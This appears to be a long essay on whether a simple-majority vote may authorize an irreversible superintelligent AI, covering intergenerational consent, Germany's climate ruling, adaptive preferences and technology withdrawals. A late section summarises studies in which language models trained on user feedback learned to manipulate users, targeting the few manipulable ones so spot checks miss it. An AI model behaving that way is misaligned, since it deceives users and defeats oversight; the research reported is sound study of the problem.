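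Hume had also remarked, in 1748, that human generations do not replace one another all at once as silkworms and butterflies do, so no generation ever starts afresh. Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that governing from beyond the grave was the most ridiculous of tyrannies. Yet Paine did not want laws to lapse, because he thought an old law kept its force when people who could repeal it chose not to. That argument does not apply to a law they cannot repeal. Burke gave the dead far more authority, but he thought the living were only life tenants and must not lay waste to what they would pass on. Neither view offers much support for the example act.

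### Constitutions that are hard to amend

Most countries entrench their constitutions, making them harder to change than other laws. Amending the American Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law requires two thirds of both chambers and prohibits amendments to some principles, including democracy.

In a 1988 essay on precommitment, Stephen Holmes defended entrenchment by comparing constitutions to the rules of a game or of grammar, which let people do things they otherwise couldn't. Citizens who inherit a working electoral system can argue about schools and taxes without first agreeing on how to decide. Holmes also argued that one generation may stop the next from abolishing democracy, because that protects the generation after it. His reasoning could justify a ban on superintelligence that was hard to repeal,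 if the ban preserved later voters' power to govern, but not a deployment that ended that power.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster compared such rules to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. He withdrew much of the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because the people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others. The voters in the example would also be binding others, since most of the people affected live abroad or will live in the future.

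In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka asks how inherited laws can bind anyone if legitimate government rests on consent. He thinks that living in a country can count as consent if everyone has a fair share of resources and so a real choice about where to live. People in 2090 would not have that choice if the system governed everywhere. In *The Intergenerational Case for Constitutional Rigidity* (2014), Axel Gosseries considers why later generations might benefit from constitutions that are hard to change. One reason is that a rigid constitution can keep today's majority from removing protections its successors will need.

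### Binding by law and binding by fact

These writers mostly discuss rules that enough votes could change. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, distinguishes revisable decisions, where a later majority can change the law, from reversible ones, where people can undo the consequences. A decision can be one without being the other. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, but later Germans will have to keep the waste safe for thousands of years. Conversely, several early American state constitutions declared provisions "forever inviolate", but a new constitution could still replace them.

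Later voters could amend or repeal the example act like any other statute, but repeal would only withdraw the developer's permission. It would not undo what the system had already done, so an irreversible technology binds later voters however they vote.

A government that expects to lose the next election has a reason to choose policies its opponents cannot undo. Andrae cites the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson, who in 1989 analysed how governments can limit the choices of successors with different preferences, and gave Israeli settlement building under Likud as an example. Supporters of the example act might likewise hope for a deployment that would remain in place after repeal.

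### Whether a simple majority has the authority

One of the usual reasons to accept a lost vote is that the losing side may win next time. An irreversible decision removes that reason. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that the essential feature of democracy is that "nothing is decided definitively".

Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, a study of majority voting in the European Union, proposes that outvoted minorities accept a decision more readily when they can expect to reverse it. He thinks they are less likely to accept one that affects their vital interests but matters little to the majority. He calls it subjugation when people give in only because resistance is useless. Reversibility matters, he argues, because a minority that can never become the majority on an issue has lost its share in deciding it. His claims are about when people accept decisions, but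 this reason also bears on when they should.

Nadia's position is worse, because she had no say in the decision. She had no say in laws passed before she was born either, but she and her contemporaries can repeal those laws, and that power makes up for the vote they could not cast. If the system or its owners have taken that power, nothing makes up for the missing vote. Voters in 2026 have a right to decide because it is their turn, but that does not give them a right to stop later generations from deciding.

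Handing power to the system itself raises a similar difficulty. Legislatures delegate decisions to central banks and regulators, and Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because the legislature can monitor them and take the power back. A body far more capable than its supervisors could defeat both safeguards. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one does. On that account, citizens who could not challenge a superintelligent system would be unfree even if it always treated them well.

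If this argument is right, a 90% vote is no better than a 60% vote, because no majority of living people has the right to take the decision away from later generations.

### Wars, cities, births and the decision to refuse

If the argument is taken as a rule against doing anything irreversible by simple majority, it rules out too much. Many parliaments can approve a war by a majority of one, even though the deaths it causes are irreversible. After the Great Fire of 1666, Londoners rebuilt their city largely on its old streets, which still shape the lives of people who never chose them. Births are also irreversible, and people have children without a public vote.

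Most of these examples leave the next generation in charge. Later Londoners have widened roads when they were willing to pay, and children whose births nobody voted on can eventually vote themselves. So the argument has to be narrowed to the claim that a majority may not take away later people's power to govern themselves. War is the hardest case, because losing one can take away that power. But a country under attack cannot keep its options open by waiting, and some constitutions have special rules for the decision. Germany's parliament, for example, normally needs a two-thirds majority to declare that the country is under armed attack.

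Refusing to build can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients the system would have cured. But it leaves the survivors free to decide again, unless a rival country builds its own system in the meantime. In that case, refusing could also lead to the loss of their self-government. The narrow argument is therefore a strong reason against building only if building is more likely than refusing to lead to lock-in.

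The narrow argument also depends on how likely lock-in is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly and remain under human control, later voters will keep their power, and a simple majority can approve the technology as it would approve a railway. Voters disagree about how likely lock-in is, so they also disagree about whether their own majority has the authority to decide. A reasonable response is to require the developer, which knows most about how the system works, to show that others could withdraw it.

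### The German climate ruling

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, has ruled on a law that left later generations with fewer options. In 2019 parliament required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. Several groups of complainants, including children, argued that this was too little. The case is known as *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) and the judgment that follows them set out the court's reasoning.

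The Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. Parliament had interpreted this duty as keeping warming well below 2 °C and preferably to 1.5 °C. Any such limit leaves a fixed budget of carbon dioxide, and there is no known way to remove the gas from the air on a large scale. The Act would have let Germans use up most of their share by 2030. After that, the constitution would have forced the government to restrict almost every activity that causes emissions, and nearly everything people do causes some. The judges therefore held that the Act already affected the complainants' later freedom "not only de facto but also de jure", and that Parliament had to justify this now, while it could still change course.

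The court's remedy was modest. According to its summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the judges objected that the Act included too little detail about what would happen after 2030, but they did not find the 2030 target itself too weak. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct this. Within months, parliament went further and raised the 2030 target to 65%.

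The comparison with AI fails at the central legal step. A permission to build superintelligence does not use up a measurable budget, and no constitution would oblige a later government to restrict its citizens because a developer had deployed a system. Any loss of freedom would come from the system or its owners. The right at stake would also be different. Bodle and Sina (2021) stress in *Die Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Klimaschutzgesetz* that the duty to protect life and health gives rights to people now living, not to future generations.

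One of the rulings that the Federal Constitutional Court cited is a closer precedent. In 2011, when Germans challenged the rescue of Greece during the euro crisis, the court held that the right to vote protects citizens against a parliament that gives away so much control of the budget that later parliaments cannot decide for themselves. It allowed the rescue because the sums were not large enough to have that effect. A challenge to the example act could make the same argument about control of public decisions in general.

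Such a challenge would have to rely on predictions, and *Neubauer* is useful again here. The judges said that where the science was uncertain, parliament had to take account of sufficiently reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm was possible. They based that duty on the constitution's article on the environment, however, so a court would need a reason to extend it to other matters.

The judges also held that causing only about 2% of the world's emissions did not excuse Germany, partly because other countries will make cuts only if they trust Germany to do the same. That reasoning suits an agreement between governments to hold back on AI, but it is less convincing for a country acting alone. Each tonne of carbon Germany saves does a little good whatever others do, while one country's restraint on AI may achieve nothing if a rival builds the same system.

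The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal lost. The judges reasoned that future German restrictions on emissions would not apply to them, and left open whether Germany owed them protection from climate damage. A superintelligent system could restrict foreigners directly, so the judges' reasoning about restrictions would not exclude them from a case about AI.

Kotulla and Kotulla (2022), in *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Klimaschutz*, report doubts about whether a court should take such framework decisions away from an elected parliament. The objection would be stronger if judges blocked an act that 60% of voters had just approved. Judges could weaken it by following *Neubauer* and ordering parliament to add the missing safeguards.

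### Supermajorities and a second parliament

Parliament could write stricter voting rules into the act without waiting for a court. Madison thought a constitution could demand more than a bare majority if people judged it useful. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, in a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule does not treat the options alike because it favours the status quo. This preference is hard to defend when both options are equally easy to correct, but easier to defend when one may leave nobody able to choose again.

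The table applies several rules to the example referendum, in which 31.5 million of the 45 million registered voters took part.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than 15.75 million yes votes | Passes with 18.9 million |
| Denmark's rule for constitutional referendums | A majority that includes at least 40% of the electorate, or 18 million | Passes by 0.9 million |
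| Two thirds of votes cast | 21 million | Fails by 2.1 million |
| Sweden's rule for constitutional changes | Two votes in parliament on the same text, with a general election between them | Undecided until after the election |

None of these thresholds is obviously the right one. A high threshold for changing a rule also protects whoever benefits from that rule. Vobruba describes how Spain kept its favourable share of European Union funds by insisting that any change to the rules before 2007 needed unanimity. If withdrawing the permission also took two thirds, just over a third of voters could preserve it for the developer against everyone else's wishes. Parliament should therefore require a large majority to grant the permission but only a simple majority to withdraw it.

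Sweden requires only a simple majority in each vote, but makes up for this low threshold by requiring an election in between. Over four years in the example country, about 2.4 million residents would die, and perhaps 2.8 million teenagers would reach voting age. The yes side won by 6.3 million votes, so new voters would be unlikely to reverse the result by themselves. What everyone learned in those years would matter more. If parliament let the developer build and test the system after the first vote, but not deploy it until the second, voters would have evidence to discuss by the election. This assumes that testing is safe, and voters might still choose their representatives over other issues, such as taxes. Denmark keeps other issues from deciding the outcome by holding a referendum after the second vote in parliament.

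A second vote protects the 12.6 million people who voted no and the teenagers, but it does nothing for Nadia, who would not be born for another 60 years.

### The principle that everyone affected should have a say

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin asked who should have a vote. A democracy cannot settle this by voting, because it would first have to know who could take part in that vote. The most natural answer is to include everyone the decision affects, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

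This suits superintelligence rather well, though it looks absurd for a city's parking charges. The yes voters are a tiny share of the people now alive, and about eight billion more people will probably be born between 2026 and 2090. Andrae describes the idea behind judging decisions by their reversibility as an imaginary vote by all living and future members of a nation. Nobody could count such a vote, and anyone who claimed to know its result would be relying on hypothetical consent.

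Goodin thought that if a country could not give outsiders a vote, it could limit what its decisions did to them or compensate them for the damage. Compensation is little use to people who have lost their self-government, because whoever took it would also decide whether to pay. Limiting the effects is more promising. Under that approach, the example country could permit superintelligence by majority vote only if foreigners could keep the system out of their own affairs and later voters could shut it down. Nobody yet knows whether any superintelligent system could meet those conditions.

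## Judging a choice that changes the people who will judge it

Even if later voters could shut the system down, they might not want to, because living with it might have changed what they care about. Suppose a pollster asks adults in 2090 about the example vote, and 80% are glad it passed. The poll would be good evidence that the voters chose well if those adults had simply seen how things turned out, but much weaker evidence if their values had shifted to suit the world the vote created.

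### Choices that change the chooser

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through personal decisions, such as whether to have a child. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that an experience can transform someone in two ways. It can teach her something she could not have learned without it, such as what being a parent is like. It can also change her core beliefs, values or habits. Having a child often does both. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), Sebo and Paul note that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they have.

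Standard decision theory requires people to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul thinks a childless woman cannot do this for parenthood, because she cannot judge the value of an experience she cannot imagine. If she has the child, she will learn how she values parenthood, but she will never find out how she would have valued her other life. People in 2090 would have the same difficulty, because they would know their own world but could only imagine the one in which the voters had refused.

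Critics reply that people can choose sensibly without knowing what an experience will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what it is like. Looking seems reasonable. Paul answers that people who rely on others' verdicts are not choosing by their own values. Voters on superintelligence lack even those verdicts, because no country has experienced it.

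The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the problem earlier in *Big Decisions* (2006). She argued that decision theory works for ordinary decisions but not for very small or very big ones, just as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. A decision is big, in her sense, if it changes the core of who someone is, cannot be revoked, is made knowingly, and leaves the person still thinking about the option they rejected. She also described people who drift into a new life through small steps and never face the big decision. The example referendum is a big decision that a country makes openly, while a country that handed its work to AI one office at a time would be drifting.

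### From one person to a society

Sebo and Paul think groups can be transformed too. A company that hires new staff or adopts a new policy may end up with different priorities, even though it has no experiences of its own. The change need not be sudden. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually.

A society's values change partly because its members change their minds and partly because new members replace them. By 2090 almost all the voters of 2026 will be dead, so most of the change by then would come from replacement. But values could also change much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a past century's changes squeezed into a decade. Those changes included the spread of feminism, animal rights and universal human rights, along with fascism and Maoism. If AI brought moral change at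 that pace, most of the voters of 2026 would live to judge their own decision by new standards.

### Sour grapes

The best-known account of how circumstances shape what people want is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who measures welfare by whether people get what they want, because a government could satisfy its citizens by taking away their options until they stopped minding.

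Someone who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life offers, or may just have got used to it. Elster suggested that if she moves back and still prefers the city, she probably learned something, but if her old preference returns, she had only adapted.

Nobody could apply this check to an irreversible deployment, because there would be nothing to move back to. Suppose Nadia, born in 2090, tells an interviewer at 40 that elections sound tedious and she is glad to be rid of them. She may have compared two ways of governing and preferred hers, or, like the fox, she may have come to dislike what she cannot have. She has never been able to vote, so neither she nor the interviewer can find out which. If some countries had kept the system out of their affairs, people could move between them and the countries that adopted it, and researchers could see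 whose preferences stayed the same.

### How the ventilator changed the rules about death

Technologies can also change moral standards, a process philosophers call technomoral change. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues argued that people who assess a new technology by present standards overlook that it may alter those standards. In a 2023 article, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra classified the ways this happens. Technologies give people new options, shift the balance of power in their relationships, and change what they notice. Jeroen Hopster and colleagues studied historical examples, including the contraceptive pill, in *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (2022).

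The mechanical ventilator is a well-documented case. Before doctors began using ventilators widely in the 1950s, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Ventilators kept the hearts of some such patients beating. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors should treat permanent loss of all brain function as death. It argued that these patients were a burden on their families and hospitals, and that the old definition caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. In 1970 Kansas adopted a legal definition of death that included brain death, and the other American states followed. Japanese law did not let surgeons take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997.

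In 1950, most people would have thought that a surgeon who removed a beating heart from a warm body was a killer. Many people now see the same operation as a gift from the dead. Part of this change may be learning, since doctors have seen many of these patients and can predict that they will not wake. Part may be adaptation, because the new definition of death was so useful to everyone else, as the committee openly acknowledged. People still disagree about how much each contributed, even though more than half a century has passed and the old standard is well recorded. Superintelligence could change many more standards at once.

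In his work on designing for value change, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel recommends technologies that later users can adapt, because engineers cannot predict which values those users will hold. The example act instead leaves later users with a technology they cannot adapt.

### Whether later approval can count as consent

Consent can arguably come after the act. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter defended some interference with people for their own good, provided that they consent to it, even if only afterwards. If you grab a stranger who is about to step in front of a bus, he has not agreed to it, but his thanks afterwards seem enough to justify it. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about the painting) had similarly described parents' authority as a wager that the child will eventually see that they were right.

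Retroactive consent suits future people unusually well. Nadia cannot consent in 2026, but she could as an adult, and her consent would then be actual, not hypothetical. However, she could waive only her own complaint, and the voters would have to act without her permission, even if they hoped she would consent later.

The more serious objection is that the act may have produced the approval. If later approval were enough to justify an act, a government could justify almost anything by changing its citizens' minds thoroughly enough afterwards, and the most effective brainwashing would be the easiest to justify.

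Economists met a version of this problem with "nudges", small changes in how governments present choices, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a government nudging a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He bonds with the child and is delighted, so the nudge passes the test, although it led him to something he didn't want and changed what he wanted. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) add that the test may give no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. The same could be true of a whole country. If 80% of people would be glad in 2090 after a yes vote, but 80% would also be glad after a no vote, we couldn't use their approval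 to tell which was better.

Still, some approval should count even though the act helped to produce it. Learning to read makes people value reading, and few people hold that against schools. Literate people's approval probably counts because they can read arguments against schools, change their minds and act on them. Approval of a superintelligent system would deserve similar respect if people could hear the case against the system from sources it did not control, and could still get rid of it.

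Pettigrew doubts that the wrong lies in the loss of autonomy. Nobody chooses all of their own goals, and the adoptive father endorses his new ones on reflection. Pettigrew is troubled by who shaped those goals. A government, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, should not be forming their goals, for the same reason that a government should not order schools to teach its party's propaganda. A company that ran the only superintelligent system would have at least as much power as most governments.

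Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after the choice fails too. In his example, a woman rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Having a child would make her so much harder to please that she would rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. She would approve of having the child both beforehand and afterwards, yet she would value her life at 12, when she could have stayed childless and valued it at 120. By the same reasoning, a decision could win 60% of the vote in 2026 and 80% approval in 2090 and still be bad.

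### Adding up the ratings of different judges

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of selves at different times and averages what those selves value. In a draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and working in conservation. She rates the police job at 3 and conservation at 5, but if she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate that job at 10. If she gives her past selves no weight, she should join as long as her present self gets less than five sevenths of the total weight.

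The table shows invented figures for each group's average rating of each outcome in the example vote, out of 100. The second row shows the ratings of people whose values changed because the technology was built.

| | Build | Do not build |
|---|---|---|
| People in 2026 | 40 | 60 |
| People changed by building | 90 | 20 |

On average, the people of 2026 give not building a higher rating than building, even though 60% of voters approved it. This could happen if yes voters rated building only 10 points higher than not building, while everyone else rated it 65 points lower.

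Let *w* be the weight on present people and 1 − *w* the weight on changed people. If both groups judge both outcomes, building scores 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) and not building scores 60*w* + 20(1 − *w*). Building scores higher when *w* is below about 0.78.

Under Pettigrew's rule, only the people who would live in an outcome rate it. In this example, nobody's values change if the country does not build, so everyone rates that outcome at 60. Building still scores 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*), which now exceeds 60 only when *w* is below 0.60.

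With a weight of 0.70, the choice of method determines whether building or not building scores higher. Building scores 55 on either method. Not building scores 48 if the method lets the changed people rate it, and 60 if it doesn't. The difference comes entirely from the changed people's rating of 20, which reflects their dismay at a world they would never live in and which nobody in that world would feel.

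Pettigrew imagines two menus to show why such ratings should not count. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, but hate the sorbet slightly more, and you get the ice cream. In both cases you would prefer the ice cream, but it is clearly better to love your dessert than to hate it.

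A defender of the vote could say that the changed people's rating of 20 reflects knowledge. Most people today would give a very low rating to surgery without anaesthetics, and they understand its horrors better than patients in 1800, who had no alternative to compare it with. But if the people of 2026 are underestimating how much disease harms them, the remedy is to correct their rating. If good information lowered it from 60 to 50, Pettigrew's rule would favour building at any weight below 0.80. People who live in a different world would then need to be consulted only for facts.

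Comparing the numbers also requires both groups to use the same scale. Psychologists and economists can measure how strongly one person wants something by asking what risks she would take to get it. A rating of 70 means that she would accept a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst in exchange for what she rated. That does not show that one person's 70 equals another's. Pettigrew compares the mistake of treating them as equal to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If the changed people's ratings were worth half as much on the scale used in 2026, they would become 45 and 10, and building would never win under his rule.

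### Whose weight, and how much

Pettigrew thinks people must normally give each of their selves some weight, except selves whose values they find abhorrent. But a self's weight should shrink as its values move further from their present ones, so they may give less to selves they hardly recognize. This limits how far a developer could justify building a system by making people enthusiastic about the world it creates. Suppose the system made people rate their world at 900. If the weights were fixed, Pettigrew's rule would favor building it unless present people had nearly 98% of the weight.

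Such discounting is much harder to accept between different people. I can perhaps discount my older self because I find his opinions alien, but voters cannot discount Nadia for that reason. Slave owners in 1800 would have found their descendants' values alien, and the descendants were right. If each person counted equally, and eight billion people were born between 2026 and 2090, present people would have about half the weight. Building would then win by 65 to 60 on Pettigrew's rule and by 65 to 40 on the other.

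People also resist the idea that their later selves have the right to speak for them. In one of Parfit's stories, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him, so he asks his wife to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. Voters who cared deeply about self-government could warn the people of 2090 against ceasing to care about it, but could not similarly disown them if they did, because most of them would be other people with lives of their own, not corrupted versions of the voters.

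Pettigrew also admits that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely the outcomes are described. In his example, a man considers adopting a girl called Sophie. If the outcome of adopting is described only as becoming her parent, adoption scores 2 against 1 for remaining childless. If the outcomes specify whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, and the man's tastes shift with his guesses about her, adoption scores 0. Pettigrew recommends describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. Voters could not do this for people whose concerns they cannot foresee.

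### Testing for attachment to the status quo

Someone who favours the voters' present values may just be attached to the way things are. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about enhancing human intelligence. If people think that more of something would be bad and that less of it would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount is best. Otherwise, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is already in place.

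Many people who oppose superintelligence would not want to lose the AI they already use, so they have to answer this test. They can say that beyond some level of AI capability, people may no longer be able to correct their mistakes. That is a reason to stop short of superintelligence, but someone who wants to freeze AI at its 2026 level needs a further argument.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is stricter. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe therapy can raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the chemical disappears, and people will become cleverer than before unless they reverse the therapy. Hardly anyone would want to reverse it, which suggests the therapy would have been good even if the chemical had never appeared.

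To adapt this to the example vote, suppose that resistant bacteria were about to undo a century of medicine, and only a superintelligent system could find new drugs fast enough. The country builds the system, and people stay as healthy as before. Then the bacteria die out, and the country has to decide whether to switch the system off. Someone who would keep it running has reason to think that building it would have been good even without the bacteria. Someone who would switch it off because the country had lost control of its own decisions is not just attached to the status quo, because the status quo now includes the system.

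Present voters can answer this question, so their answer does not depend on a future public's approval. But it depends on imagining the outcome correctly, and Paul would doubt that they could. Bostrom and Ord also accepted that the risks and costs of a change can be good reasons to refuse it, so their tests cannot show that an uncertain deployment is worth the risk.

People in 2090 could be biased in the same way. If they thought it would be bad to give the system either more or less control, they would also need to explain why the amount it had in 2090 happened to be right.

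### AI systems that change what their users want

Cars and the pill changed people's values only as a side effect. An AI system can also talk to people individually, and its developer may train it on their approval. It can then score well by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want to match what it gives them.

Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Developers often train AI systems as if users' preferences never changed, which can reward a system for influencing those preferences. The researchers compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, including satisfying the user's initial preferences. Each either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious, and the researchers suspected there was no simple solution. The voters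 face a similar problem. Counting only the values of 2026 ignores what people learn later, but counting only the values of 2090 rewards whoever can change people's values before then.

In a related experiment, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Some models learned to manipulate the users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to identify them and treat everyone else normally, so a check of a few typical conversations might have found nothing wrong. Real people, though, might have been harder to fool or might have complained.

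Studies of real people measure smaller changes. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about political issues. The conversations changed some opinions, and methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than changing their values, and the experiment did not test the effects of years of daily conversation.

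*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Automated classifiers found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study did not follow users to see how their lives changed. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement. The developer in the example vote could offer its users' ratings as proof that the public approved, but those ratings might be highest where the system had done most to shape users' views.

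## Withdrawing consent after deployment

Some people who approved the system in the example referendum might later regret it and want to withdraw their consent. Medical research has the most detailed rules about withdrawing consent. A participant can usually leave a study, but she cannot always undo what researchers have already done.

### What research participants can take back

The Nuremberg Code gave people a fairly narrow right to stop an experiment. They could end it if they reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to them. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, is broader. It requires researchers to tell participants that they can withdraw at any time without reprisal.

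Withdrawing consent mainly affects what happens afterward. Someone who leaves a drug trial stops taking the tablets, but if the US Food and Drug Administration regulates the trial, the researchers keep the data they already have on her. Deleting the data of everyone who dropped out could make a harmful drug look safe. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from about half a million volunteers, will stop giving researchers a volunteer's data if she asks, but it cannot remove her data from finished studies.

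In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and their account of the migrations contradicted the tribe's own. In 2010 Arizona State University returned the remaining samples and paid 41 members $700,000, but nobody could take back what the scientists had published.

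An organ donor can do little to withdraw consent after the transplant. In 2009 Richard Batista, a surgeon in New York State, asked his estranged wife to return the kidney he had given her in 2001 or pay him $1.5 million. A court official rejected both demands.

The right to withdraw is most disputed where leaving a study could endanger other people. A patient who receives a pig's organ might catch an animal virus and pass it to people who never agreed to the experiment, so American guidelines ask recipients to accept monitoring for life. In 2007 Monique Spillman and Robert Sade proposed that, before the operation, these patients should have to give up the right to withdraw. Their proposal is meant to protect other people, but it conflicts with the Declaration of Helsinki.

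A citizen of the example country cannot leave the system by herself, as a research participant can leave a study, because she would still live under it after withdrawing her consent. The 12.6 million people who voted no have no consent to withdraw. The public could revoke the authorization, but only collectively.

### Mill on giving up freedom for good

The public can meaningfully revoke its consent only if it still has some control over what it permitted. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against giving up that control in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally let people run their own lives, partly because a person's choice is evidence that she finds what she chose desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells herself into slavery gives up all later choices, so her remaining a slave is no evidence that she still wants to be one. The usual reason for respecting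 her choice no longer applies. Mill concluded that the law should not enforce the contract, since the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

John Stuart Mill doubted that people should ever be completely barred from backing out of an agreement, unless it was about money. But he added that someone who has encouraged others to build their lives around a promise owes them something if she breaks it. A country that switched off a superintelligent system might similarly owe something to patients who had come to rely on drugs the system provided.

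Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Those who agree can point out that the law already allows permanent choices, such as donating a kidney. This is a serious argument for letting an adult give up her own freedom, but voters who approve an irreversible technology would also be giving up other people's.

Philosophers had argued about that case long before Mill. Hugo Grotius claimed in 1625 that a people may hand itself over to a ruler, just as a man may make himself a slave. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free. He concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, in which case it would no longer be arbitrary.

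The example act is written as a permission that a later parliament could repeal. It becomes a permanent transfer of power once the public can no longer have the system removed. This could happen without any change to the act's wording, if the system's weights are published or people grow too dependent on it.

The voters could reply that they accepted only a risk of losing control, whereas a slave loses her freedom for certain. Soldiers risk capture, but few people think enlisting resembles slavery. The comparison with soldiers is fair if the risk is small and the voters could not easily have reduced it. But parliament could easily have written a power of withdrawal into the example act, and it could have required the developer to keep the weights private.

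### What a public needs in order to revoke

To withdraw a technology, the public needs to know that something is wrong, which usually requires information from someone other than the company that sells it. It needs the legal power to order a withdrawal and someone with the physical means to carry it out. It also needs a workable alternative, because no government will shut down a system its hospitals depend on without a replacement. Enough people must still want the withdrawal by the time it becomes possible. The lack of any one of these can keep a technology in use.

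Governments have withdrawn some widely used technologies, and the dates in the table show how long it took to meet these needs. The starting dates are a matter of judgement, since someone had usually worried earlier.

| Technology | Warning | Binding decision | Completion | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973 in the United States, after 51 years | 2021 worldwide, after another 48 | Lead in soil and in people's bones |
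| CFCs | 1974 | 1987, after 13 years | 2010, after another 23 | Gases that stay in the air for 50 to 100 years |
| German nuclear power | 1986 | 2002, after 16 years | 2023, after another 21 | About 1,900 containers of highly radioactive waste |

Experts knew about the risks of leaded petrol for decades before the public did. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and in 1922 scientists warned the US Surgeon General that it could poison people. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924. The manufacturers suspended sales the next year, but a government committee found no grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research on the health effects.

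In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. In 1973 the government ordered refiners to start cutting the lead in petrol. Carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet pollution rules. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The lead in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, but the damage to people who were exposed as children cannot be undone.

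Legal power was the hardest requirement to meet in withdrawing CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. No country could solve the problem alone, since the gases spread around the world. Two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

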